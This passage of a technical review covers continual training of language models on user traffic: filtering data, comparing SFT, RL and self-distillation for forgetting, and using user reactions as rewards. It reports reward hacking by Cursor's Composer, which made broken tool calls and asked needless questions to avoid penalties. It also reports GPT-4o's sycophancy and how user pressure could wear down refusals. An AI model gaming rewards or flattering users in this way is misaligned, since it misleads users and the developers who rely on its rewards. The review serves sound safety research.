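| Request | Answer | Loss per token | Gradient length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recite the alphabet | the 26 letters | 0.5 | not computed | discarded at step 2 |
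| Explain photosynthesis | a long explanation | 2.0 | 3 | not selected |
| Write to a landlord | a short letter | 2.5 | 4 | selected |
| Classify a film review | "Negative" | 3.0 | 9 | not selected |
| Name a landlocked country | "Bolivia" | 5.0 | not computed | discarded at step 2 |

The mean loss is 2.6 and the standard deviation is about 1.5, so the filter keeps examples with losses between roughly 1.1 and 4.1. The three remaining examples have a median gradient length of 4. Twenty percent of five examples is one, so the model trains only on the letter, whose gradient length equals the median. If the developer kept two, the second would be the explanation, because its gradient length is 1 away from the median and the film review's is 5 away.

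In Bach and colleagues' experiment on Dolly, the examples with gradient lengths nearest the median did less damage than random examples or those with the longest gradients. On Qwen2.5-7B, the final ASR was 5.8% for the median set, 12.7% for random examples and 18.4% for the longest gradients. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was 4.9% for the median set. All three sets were the same size, so the number of examples cannot explain the differences.

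The method also helped when models learned four tasks in a row: Dolly, school mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. Averaged over the sequence, Qwen2.5-7B had an ASR of 36.7% with ordinary training, 31.1% with random selection and 10.2% with selection near the median. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 44.2%, 31.9% and 18.3%. Random selection alone achieved almost half of Llama's improvement, perhaps because the model trained on fewer examples.

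Choosing the examples with the shortest gradients was safer still. In the four-task sequence, it gave an ASR of 8.4% on Qwen2.5-7B and 13.3% on Llama. Average task performance was 0.8 and 1.9 points lower, respectively, than with selection near the median. This is a reasonable trade for a developer who cares most about safety, although the model learns least from these examples because they change it least.

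Bach and colleagues examined 10,000 Dolly examples to see what the method was discarding. Answers with long gradients averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for those near the median and 201.7 for those with the shortest gradients. Many of the long-gradient answers came from classification tasks and questions about a supplied passage. The model normally answers at length, so it assigns a low probability to a one-word answer even when the answer is correct, which produces a high loss and a long gradient.

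This fits the idea that refusals depend on the first few words of an answer, since a very short answer trains little besides the opening. But the audit makes it unclear how much of the benefit comes from gradient length and how much from avoiding short answers. If answer length explains most of it, a developer could get a similar result by counting tokens, which takes almost no computation.

Gradient clipping was much less effective than dropping the examples. It scales down any gradient above a chosen length, so the model trains on the same data but takes smaller steps. In the four-task sequence, the best clipping setting reduced Qwen2.5-7B's ASR only to 31.2%. The content or format of the examples therefore seems to matter, as well as the size of the steps they cause.

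### Predicting changes in character

A developer worried about a particular trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), can screen for examples likely to strengthen it. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. Their method can derive a vector from a plain description of the trait, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

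Researchers usually find such a direction by comparing the model's activations under opposite instructions. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses 30 questions, each combined with five system prompts that encourage the trait and five that discourage it. This gives 150 sets of activations on each side. The trait's direction is the difference between the two sides' averages, scaled to length one.

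Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula for scoring training data with a persona vector:

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here v is the persona vector, x is the prompt, y is the training answer and y′ is the answer the model would give on its own. The function a gives the model's activations for a prompt and answer. Suppose a flattering training answer has a value of 2.0 along the sycophancy direction and the model's own answer has a value of 0.5. The score is then 1.5, which suggests that training on this answer would make the model more sycophantic. If the model's own answer is equally flattering, the score is zero, so training on the example should add no sycophancy. A version that takes less compute omits y′.

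Kowal and colleagues tested the version that needs less compute on the English part of OASST1, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, about 2 to 3% of which are toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on all of it raised a measure of conversational ability from 38 to 67, but also raised an "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that scored lowest for evil produced the same conversational ability with an evil score of 0.8.

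This is encouraging because the data came from real people and the filter did not reduce measured ability. However, the evil score was low in every case. The starting model also had no instruction training, so it may have needed only a few examples to learn how to hold a conversation. A deployed model can already do that, and an update is supposed to teach it something more specific.

The screen was less reliable when the flaw in the data had little obvious connection to the trait. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models on datasets in which half the answers were faulty, then removed the examples with the highest scores for evil and trained again. This worked well for bad medical advice and offensive opinions. For errors in school mathematics, scoring the answers alone sometimes failed to identify the harmful examples at all. Comparing each answer with the model's own helped in some cases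 but was still less reliable than influence functions, a much slower method that estimates how each training example changes the model's behaviour.

Any method that scores one example at a time also struggles when a trait is spread thinly over the whole dataset. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied a model trained on about 260,000 pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Training made the model abandon correct answers under pressure more often, 32% of the time instead of 12%, although the pairs contained no visible example of this behaviour. Removing the 60,000 pairs that most resembled the change inside the model did not reduce the behaviour.

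The cause was which models wrote the answers. In about half of the pairs, the preferred answer came from a large model that often gave in to users, and the rejected one from a small model that rarely did. When the researchers trained a model on these pairs alone, it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers, the rate was 0.6%. A developer who builds pairs from several models should therefore compare those models' habits, because inspecting individual pairs may not reveal the problem.

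Reading a whole dataset can help predict the side effects of training on it, but the predictions are still unreliable. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) showed machine-learning researchers ordinary-looking datasets and asked them to predict a side effect of training on each. The researchers were right in 63% of trials and a frontier language model in 86%, compared with 50% for guessing. Ye and colleagues had sought out datasets with unexpected effects, so people might do better on ordinary data. But such effects do occur in practice, as when a business-skills dataset made Anthropic's deployed model Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

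Chen and colleagues set a harder task, predicting whether a dataset would significantly increase a particular fault in a particular model. Frontier models did little better than chance when asked directly. A system that combined a language model's analysis of the data with records of how often each fault had appeared in earlier training was right 69.7% of the time on a balanced test. When the researchers used the system's signals to filter UltraChat, a large public chat dataset, the resulting models usually did better on multiple-choice questions about misaligned behaviour, but the filter showed little advantage in open-ended conversations.

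### The case against heavy filtering

Every filter removes useful examples along with damaging ones. Bach and colleagues trained three models on the medical exam questions. With selection near the median, all three scored 1.8 to 4.3 points lower on those questions than with ordinary training. They also scored lower than with random selection, so the smaller amount of data does not fully explain the loss. The questions are multiple choice with short answers, a format the method tends to discard.

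Selection also helped the models retain what they had learned earlier. On Qwen3-4B, ordinary training on the medical questions reduced the mathematics score from 76.6% to 44.1%. With selection near the median, it fell only from 69.9% to 67.4%. The model learned slightly less about medicine, which was a worthwhile tradeoff in this case but would not be if the update were meant to improve medical answers.

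The filter could do more harm in mixed traffic. After Dolly, each batch in these experiments contained a single task, so the median represented that task. A batch of user traffic contains many tasks, and an unusual one may lie far from the overall median. Models also tend to predict rare languages and file formats badly, so those examples have a high loss. The filter may then discard the examples the model has most to learn from. Selecting examples separately within each task would reduce this risk, if the developer can identify the tasks.

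Scoring also takes time. Bach and colleagues' method increased training time by about half. Kowal and colleagues scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds with the faster persona screen, 142 seconds when the model also had to write its own answers, and 1,161 seconds with influence functions. At those speeds, a million conversations would take 16 hours, 39 hours and 13 days. More hardware would shorten this, but a developer who updates a model every five hours would need a great deal of it to score all its traffic with the slower methods.

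Most of the safety benefit may not require heavy filtering. On Qwen3-4B, Bach and colleagues found an average ASR of 6.0% when they kept 20% of the examples and 6.6% when they kept 60%, compared with 16.6% for ordinary training. The loss filter already removes about a third of the examples, so keeping 60% means keeping nearly everything that passes it. Discarding the examples with extreme losses may therefore account for most of the drop in ASR on this model. That step requires no gradients and takes little enough compute to use for frequent updates, although developers would need to confirm the result on their own model.

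Even strict filtering doesn't prevent all the damage. The attack success rate (ASR) still rose after training on the Dolly examples nearest the median, and even the Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety made another model comply with many requests it had previously refused. Misalignment can also follow training on harmless data. In *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in misalignment research, 54 of 918 coherent responses (5.9%) from a model trained on unusual aesthetic preferences were misaligned. A developer who filters traffic still has to choose a training objective for the remaining data, and that choice can matter enough that researchers have also trained on uncurated WildChat conversations.

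## Choosing the training objective: imitation, reinforcement learning or self-distillation

Two developers can train the same model on the same prompts, reach the same accuracy on the new task, and lose different amounts of what the model could do before. Most prompts have many good answers, and the training objective affects which of them the model ends up giving. SFT pulls the model towards the answers in the data, however unlikely the model found them. RL chooses among answers that the model already produces. Written as formulas, the two losses are:

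SFT loss = −E[log π(y|x)], with y taken from the training data

RL loss = −E[A(x, y) log π(y|x)], with y written by the current model

E is the average over prompts and answers, and A is the advantage.

### How far each objective moves the model

Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 10% and C 30%, where A and B are right and C is wrong. A developer could have the model answer repeatedly, keep only the right answers and train on those. The model would then give A about 86% of the time and B 14%, the same six-to-one ratio as before. If the developer instead used SFT on a dataset in which the answer is always B, the model would also always be right, but it would have changed much more.

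KL divergence puts a number on the change:

KL(new, base) = Σ new(y) log [new(y) / base(y)]

The base is the model before training, and the sum runs over all answers. Reweighting the right answers makes each 1/0.7 times as likely, so the sum is log(1/0.7) = 0.36 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Imitating only B makes the sum log(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats.

Shenfeld and colleagues proved that keeping only the base model's right answers gives the smallest possible KL(new, base) for a model that is always right. They also proved, under idealized assumptions, that RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest correct solution the model can represent. Neural networks do not meet those assumptions exactly, so experiments are needed to determine whether RL stays close to the base model in practice.

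### The KL law

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use (turning a request into the right software call), trying dozens of settings for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). The RL reward depended only on correctness, with no penalty for moving away from the base model. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. The RL models kept nearly all of their earlier scores as they learned the new task, while the SFT models lost more the better they learned it. Larger SFT models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same tradeoff on chemistry.

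Finding the cause required far more training runs than is practical with a language model, so the experiment used a small network that learned to recognize clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so many different sets of answers were equally correct. Further training on digits alone then showed how much the network forgot about clothing.

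Forgetting followed the same curve under both objectives when plotted against the KL divergence between the base and the new model, measured on the new task. A quadratic fit to KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34 to 58%. In the language models, the KL fit explained 71%. Developers could use this relationship to estimate forgetting from the new data alone, without testing every old ability.

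The law uses KL(base, new), the opposite direction from the one in the proof. KL(base, new) is large when the new model stops giving answers that the base often gave, while KL(new, base) is large when it starts giving answers that the base rarely gave. In the example above, KL(base, new) is infinite for both new models because neither ever answers C. If each model kept a 1% chance of every answer it had dropped, the values would be 0.78 nats for reweighting and 3.25 for imitating B. Both directions rank the two models in the same order here, and in the toy network KL(new, base) predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93. The two directions can disagree in other cases, so the proof does not establish the law.

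If KL divergence determines forgetting, SFT should cause little forgetting when its training answers are close to what the model already does. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the mix of correct labels closest to the toy network's own predictions and used it to label the digits. SFT on these "oracle" labels caused even less forgetting than RL. Because the SFT loss stayed the same, this is good evidence that the choice of answers matters more than the algorithm. But the test was possible only because the network had ten possible outputs, and nobody can calculate the closest correct distribution over every possible essay.

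### The dispute over why reinforcement learning forgets less

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, found a similar gap in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text. After it had learned seven tasks in a row, its scores had fallen from their best by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO, a common RL method. The model did not always learn as much with RL, and on questions about pathology images it reached 41.3% with GRPO and 62.2% with SFT.

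Mixing the tasks, which is closer to user traffic, did little to protect the model's other knowledge during SFT. Training on all seven tasks together lowered its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, from 47.5% to 33.2%, compared with 30.6% after SFT on the tasks in sequence. After GRPO on the tasks in sequence, the score was 48.3%.

The researchers disagree about the cause. Shenfeld and colleagues understood Lai and colleagues to be crediting negative examples, the wrong answers that RL makes less likely. To test this, Shenfeld's group compared four objectives on the chemistry questions. Two trained the model on its own answers (on-policy) and two on fixed answers, and one of each pair included negative examples. The model forgot little with either on-policy objective and more with either of the others, so negative examples made little difference to forgetting.

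The June 2026 version of the paper by Lai and colleagues gives a different explanation, based on how GRPO calculates the advantage. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is right, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero. With RL, the model therefore learns nothing from prompts it has mastered or cannot yet do, while SFT trains on all of them.

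In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) report results that count against both parts of this explanation. They tested REINFORCE, an older RL method that does not compare answers within a group and so continues to train on prompts the model has mastered. Llama-3.1-8B forgot roughly as little with REINFORCE as with GRPO on two of three tasks, though it also learned much less. They also had models write five answers to each prompt before training, then used SFT on the correct ones. This skips every prompt the model cannot do, yet after training this way on arithmetic puzzles, Llama-3.2-1B lost an average of 25.3 points on other tests, whereas it gained 0.6 with GRPO.

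With SFT, the model forgot much less when it wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. On-policy data is therefore the best-supported explanation, and the answers do not have to be regenerated after every update. Conversations with the current version of a deployed model are close to on-policy, but logs from several months ago contain an older model's answers. A developer could have the current model answer the old prompts again, but would then need another way to judge the new answers, because the users were reacting to the old ones.

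### Where the KL law fails

Later studies found a weaker relationship between KL divergence and forgetting. Chen and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks, which means a straight-line fit explains 27% of the variation in forgetting. RL had both the lowest divergence and the least forgetting, but divergence was a less reliable guide to forgetting when comparing one kind of SFT with another. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained on general-knowledge questions, SFT on a larger model's answers gave a higher divergence than SFT on Llama's own answers (48.4 against 39.3) but a smaller loss on other tests (28.9 points against 34.6).

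*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compared six training methods on two datasets of new facts. Greater divergence was associated with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less forgetting of instruction-following on the other. Each comparison has only six data points, too few to overturn the law that forgetting increases with divergence, but the results give developers a reason not to rely on that law alone.

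Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the law measures divergence on the wrong prompts. A model could change very little on the new task and a great deal on an old one. They proved a bound that uses the old task's prompts instead:

change in average reward ≤ B √(H·D/2)

B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D is the average KL(old, new) per token, measured along answers written by the old model. With rewards from 0 to 1 and answers of up to 200 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 nats per token guarantees that average reward changes by at most 0.1. At 0.01 nats per token, the bound is 1, which is the full reward range, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is too loose to certify most updates, but it is useful for choosing which prompts to measure.

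This criticism applies especially to refusals. Harmful requests are rare in user traffic, so the average divergence could stay low even if the model's answers to them change completely. A developer should also compare the updated model with the reference model on a separate set of harmful requests.

Luo and colleagues found that even RL caused catastrophic forgetting when a model was trained on recent image-and-text tasks, chosen because the model was unfamiliar with them and initially did badly. Similarly, in a simulation by Chen and colleagues, RL began to cause forgetting as the new behaviour moved further from anything the model already did. RL's advantage may therefore be largest when an update improves something the model can already do some of the time, as many updates based on user traffic would.

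### Self-distillation from demonstrations

RL needs a reward, and most conversations do not come with one. Self-distillation can train a model on its own answers without a reward. Distillation trains a student model to match the output probabilities of a teacher model. In self-distillation, the same model is both student and teacher, but the teacher has extra information in its prompt. Logit distillation on a buffer is a related method that uses an earlier version of the model as the teacher and trains on stored examples.

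Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, developed self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) for data that contains expert answers:

1. The student reads a question and writes its own answer.
2. The teacher reads the question and an expert's answer to it. It then computes its probabilities for every possible next token at each point in the student's answer.
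3. A training step moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Self-distillation trains the model π to respond to a prompt x as it would if it had also seen an expert's answer c. This lets the model learn from the expert without having to copy the expert's wording. The loss is KL(π(·|x), π(·|x, c)), although the opposite direction of KL worked better in practice.

On a set of tool-use problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% by itself and 100% as the teacher. The teacher's outputs also stayed fairly close to the base model's, diverging by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT on the same expert answers. A model trained on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in sequence kept its earlier skills with SDFT but lost them with SFT. Training on a fixed set of the teacher's answers worked less well than SDFT, which again suggests that on-policy answers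 matter.

SDFT required about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as much time. It also depends on how well the model uses an example in its prompt. On science questions, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but it did four points better with 7 billion parameters and seven points better with 14 billion. This trend is encouraging for large deployed models, although they are much larger than any of the models tested.

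Student models sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text..." that made sense only for the teacher. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens mostly fixed this. Refusals also depend heavily on the first few tokens, so the same fix might help preserve them, but the experiments did not include refusals.

### Learning from the user's next message

User traffic rarely contains expert answers, but users often say what was wrong with the model's answer. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) gave these messages to the teacher as extra information. Their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), computes how likely the model would have been to write each token if its prompt had included the user's next message. They call the model with this added message the hindsight policy.

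Each token gets its own advantage:

A_i = log [π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i)]

Here y_i is the token, y_<i is the answer up to that point, x is the conversation so far and o is the user's next message. Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and requests a yes-or-no answer. The model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they asked for only yes or no. The original model might have given the comma a probability of 0.6, and the hindsight policy might give it 0.06. The comma's advantage is log(0.1) = −2.3, so training makes it less likely. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.80 to 0.88, its advantage is about 0.1 and training makes it slightly more likely. When the next message is unrelated to the answer, the two probabilities are similar and the model learns little.

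Kleine Buening and colleagues first trained models on WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat conversations in which users give feedback, such as expressing dissatisfaction or asking for corrections. About 14,000 of these conversations contained a follow-up message, giving around 50,000 interactions. They then repeated the experiment on the same amount of randomly selected, uncurated WildChat data. The table shows the results as percentages, along with those for ordinary SFT on the logged answers.

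| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat quality) | IFEval (following instructions) | Arena-Hard (mathematics and code) | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 62.5 |
| SDPO on curated data | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| SDPO on uncurated data | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 58.1 |
| SDPO on curated data | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 58.0 |
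| SFT on curated data | 18.9 | 73.2 | 3.1 | 51.2 |

Training Qwen3-8B on uncurated data improved chat quality and instruction-following about half as much as training on curated data did, and slightly reduced performance in mathematics and code. This is some of the most direct evidence that a model can learn from unfiltered conversations without a general collapse in performance. However, the gains are small, and the uncurated result comes from a single model.

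The quality of the logged answers helps explain the collapse under SFT. They came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and some were worse than Qwen3-4B's own. WildFeedback also selects conversations that contain user feedback, and users expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of them, so SFT trained the model to reproduce answers that users had complained about. The comparison shows that a developer should not imitate logged answers indiscriminately, but it is weak evidence about SFT on good answers.

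SDPO was not on-policy in this experiment, because other models had written the answers. The low forgetting therefore cannot be due to on-policy data. It may come from the many tokens whose advantage was close to zero. A company training on its own model's recent traffic would have answers much closer to on-policy, which might reduce forgetting further.

### What user messages could do to refusals

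None of the benchmarks in the table or the three additional ones in the paper's appendix test refusals. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that SDPO cannot by itself distinguish harmless from adversarial feedback.

Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, the model refuses, and the user replies, "Stop lecturing me and answer." If the model would still refuse after reading this message, the refusal's probability changes little. If the message makes the model more willing to help, SDPO gives the refusal a negative advantage. Training then makes the model less likely to refuse the original request, so pressure from one user could have a lasting effect on how the model responds to users who apply none. A developer can estimate this risk before training by measuring how much such replies lower the probability of refusals.

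The method can also change behaviour quickly. In experiments with simulated users who wanted short, casual answers, a judge preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time after only 50 interactions. When the users reversed their preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. These preferences were about style, and behaviour learned in safety training may be harder to change. But the results suggest that a persistent user with a personal adapter might not need many conversations to change that behaviour too.

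One possible defence is to include safety principles in the hindsight prompt, so that the teacher interprets the user's message in light of them. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. *PolicyAlign* (2026) similarly taught safety using a teacher with a written safety policy in its prompt. This reduced the attack success rate on the AdvBench benchmark to 0% for three models and caused less over-refusal than other training methods. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), teaching safety on-policy preserved more reasoning ability than imitating safe answers. Neither result shows that the defence would still work if thousands of users argued against the principles.

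### Failures in reasoning models

Self-distillation can damage models that write out long reasoning before answering. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five such models on mathematics problems, with the full solution in the teacher's prompt. All five became worse at competition mathematics. Qwen3-1.7B's average score fell by 6.4 points, from 37.2% to 30.8%, and OLMo-7B-Think's fell by 0.8 points.

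The damage seems to come from giving the teacher the solution. Qwen3-1.7B's score rose to 39.2% when it learned from a larger model that was not given the solution, but fell to 35.0% when the larger model was given it. A teacher with the solution can reach the answer without expressing doubt or checking its work, so it gives a low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe". The student learns to use these words less often, even though it has to solve problems without the solution. The loss appeared mainly when the models had room for long reasoning. At limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the originals or better, so a test with a short limit could miss the loss.

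Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, also traced the problem to models expressing less uncertainty, and found performance drops of up to 40%. The effect was worse when the teacher had more information and the training covered few kinds of task.

SDPO on ordinary conversations may be safer for reasoning models, because a user's next message usually reveals much less than a full solution, and Kaur and colleagues found less damage when the teacher saw only the final answer. SDFT also raised OLMo-3-7B-Think's medical accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7% using expert answers without written reasoning. But Kleine Buening and colleagues limited answers to 2,048 tokens during training and did not test long reasoning separately, so developers of a reasoning model should test the model on hard problems with its full token limit.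 They could also turn off long reasoning during training, which left Qwen3-4B's average score almost unchanged in Kaur and colleagues' experiment (59.0%, compared with 59.1% before training).

### Does on-policy training preserve refusals?

Most of the evidence that on-policy training reduces forgetting comes from tests of knowledge and skills, but two of the five tests Chen and colleagues used to measure forgetting were safety datasets. GRPO lowered the average score on the five tests by at most 3.4 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.2 on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with up to 38.5 and 29.2 for SFT. An average can hide a loss on one test, but if the score on one safety dataset fell by ten points, other scores would have to rise to keep the average nearly unchanged. The results suggest that GRPO mostly preserved refusals, at least when the reward was for following instructions, answering knowledge questions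 or solving arithmetic puzzles.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, studied safety more directly. They took Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters that had undergone RL on mathematics or code, with rewards that a program could check, and tested them on five sets of harmful or sensitive prompts. Safety stayed the same or improved. Their comparison with SFT was less controlled because it used reasoning models that other groups had trained on different data.

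They also derived how the best possible RL solution changes the probability of each kind of response r:

new(r) ∝ base(r) · exp(g(r)/β)

Here g(r) is the probability that the response earns the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. If the safety of a response is unrelated to its reward, the model's average safety does not change. That condition is plausible for school mathematics, where dangerous answers get no extra reward. However, the formula adjusts each prompt separately and leaves out interference through shared weights, so it cannot show that a model trained on mathematics will still refuse a request for a weapon.

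The assumption fails when users reward harmful answers. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time, and compliance earns a reward of 1 while refusal earns 0. The best solution under the formula complies 23% of the time with β = 1 and 45% of the time with β = 0.5. On-policy training limits how far the model moves in one update, but the model still moves in the direction of the reward.

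How a model learned to be safe may affect how well its refusals survive. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), small models learned safety from a teacher that had safety built into its pretraining. Some learned on-policy, with the teacher assessing answers they wrote themselves, while others imitated the teacher's answers. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the attack success rate (ASR) rose less in the models trained on their own answers. The models that had imitated the teacher could be more fragile than models with ordinary safety training. A developer could therefore use on-policy training to prepare the reference model as well as to update it.

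## Using users' reactions as the reward

Users sometimes approve of unsafe or flattering answers. If the developer trains on that approval, the model can get worse without forgetting anything. Because the approval conflicts with the model's earlier training, it still pushes the model toward such answers even if the developer adds old safety examples or keeps the model close to the base model, which limits forgetting according to the KL law.

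Compatible preferences need not cause this problem. In an experiment by Kleine Buening and colleagues, simulated users introduced three such preferences one after another, with 500 interactions for each, and Qwen3-8B kept the earlier ones as it learned the later ones. When a preference was reversed, the new one displaced the old. Fulfilling a dangerous request is the reverse of refusing it, so learning to fulfill such requests could displace refusal in the same way.

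Self-distillation from user messages does not avoid the problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that, under idealized assumptions,

log [π(y|x, o) / π(y|x)] = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

where r is the user's hidden reward for answer y and Z is a normalizing term. The left side is the advantage that SDPO gives the whole answer, so the method implicitly trains the model to give users what they want, including users who want something harmful.

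Developers usually combine several rewards in a weighted sum, and the weights can determine which answer gets the higher total. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With a weight of 1 on quality and 0.5 on approval, the honest answer gets 1.15 and the flattering one 1.05. If the weight on approval rises to 1, the totals are 1.4 and 1.5, and training favours the flattering answer.

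### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on programmers' reactions to its work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current checkpoint.
2. Data pipelines collect billions of tokens from these interactions and turn the reactions into rewards.
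3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its tests, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
5. If the tests show no significant regressions, Cursor releases the checkpoint and starts again.

The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. The rewards are still noisy, so each update needs a large batch. Jackson and colleagues expect that older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

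Jackson and colleagues tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions of a model to different users and compares the results. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response time fell by 10.3%. These are modest improvements in things programmers care about. They reported no sample sizes or margins of error, and none of the three metrics measures safety.

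Live reactions supplement simulated training. Cursor trained Composer 2, a later model with about a trillion parameters, through RL in simulated coding sessions, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). A simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but reproducing the programmer is much harder, so Cursor also wants real reactions.

### Two faults in Cursor's reward

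Composer calls tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

On hard tasks, the model could avoid a negative expected reward by making a broken call. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, failure earns −1, and the model succeeds 20% of the time. A valid attempt then earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while an attempt with a broken call is discarded and carries no penalty. Training therefore makes valid attempts less likely. Because the probabilities must add up to one, broken calls can become more likely even though nobody rewarded them. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

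The second fault was that Composer could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a clarifying question instead of writing any, because part of the reward came from the edits it made. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask them never reversed. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward.

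Unexpected habits also appeared in simulated training. Composer 2 started to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, or to use no tool except the terminal, and Cursor added rewards to discourage such habits. Cursor also has separate tests for how the model handles ambiguous requests and whether it edits code when the user only asked a question. A developer correcting either problem needs both tests, because a model that stops asking unnecessary questions may start making unwanted edits.

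### When users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues argue that exploiting the reward is harder to get away with when real users are involved. In a simulation, a model that does this gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done, so they object, and their objections serve as bug reports. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

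This argument is convincing when users notice the harm, as they do when code fails to run. The clarifying questions are a poor example of it, though, since Cursor found that problem by monitoring the editing rate. Users may have been annoyed, but any annoyance did not lower the reward enough to stop the behaviour.

Users' reactions are an unreliable reward when the harm is hidden or the user welcomes it. Code with an undetected security hole can stay in a project for years, and an A/B test that measures how many edits users keep would count it as a success. Someone who asks for malware and gets it has no reason to complain, because other people suffer the damage. Before using a reaction as a reward, a developer should therefore work out who would notice each serious fault, and how soon.

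### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

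The weighted sum above shows how this can happen. Suppose a developer adds two rewards, each with a weight of 0.5, and both score the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. Adding either reward alone leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.1, but adding both puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.1. A developer who tests each change separately would therefore approve both. The numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not publish its weights.

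OpenAI released the model after its automated evaluations generally looked good and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users. An A/B test based on user approval is a poor check on a reward made from the same signal, because both miss the same faults.

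The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat problems with personality, deception or reliability as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned a trial phase before releases for users who want to give feedback.

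Developers who test for sycophancy also need to test whether the model still accepts correct information. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that the internal components that support deference to a user's false claims also help models revise answers using information in the conversation. Training against agreement may therefore make a model ignore users when they are right.

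### Simulated users who could be manipulated

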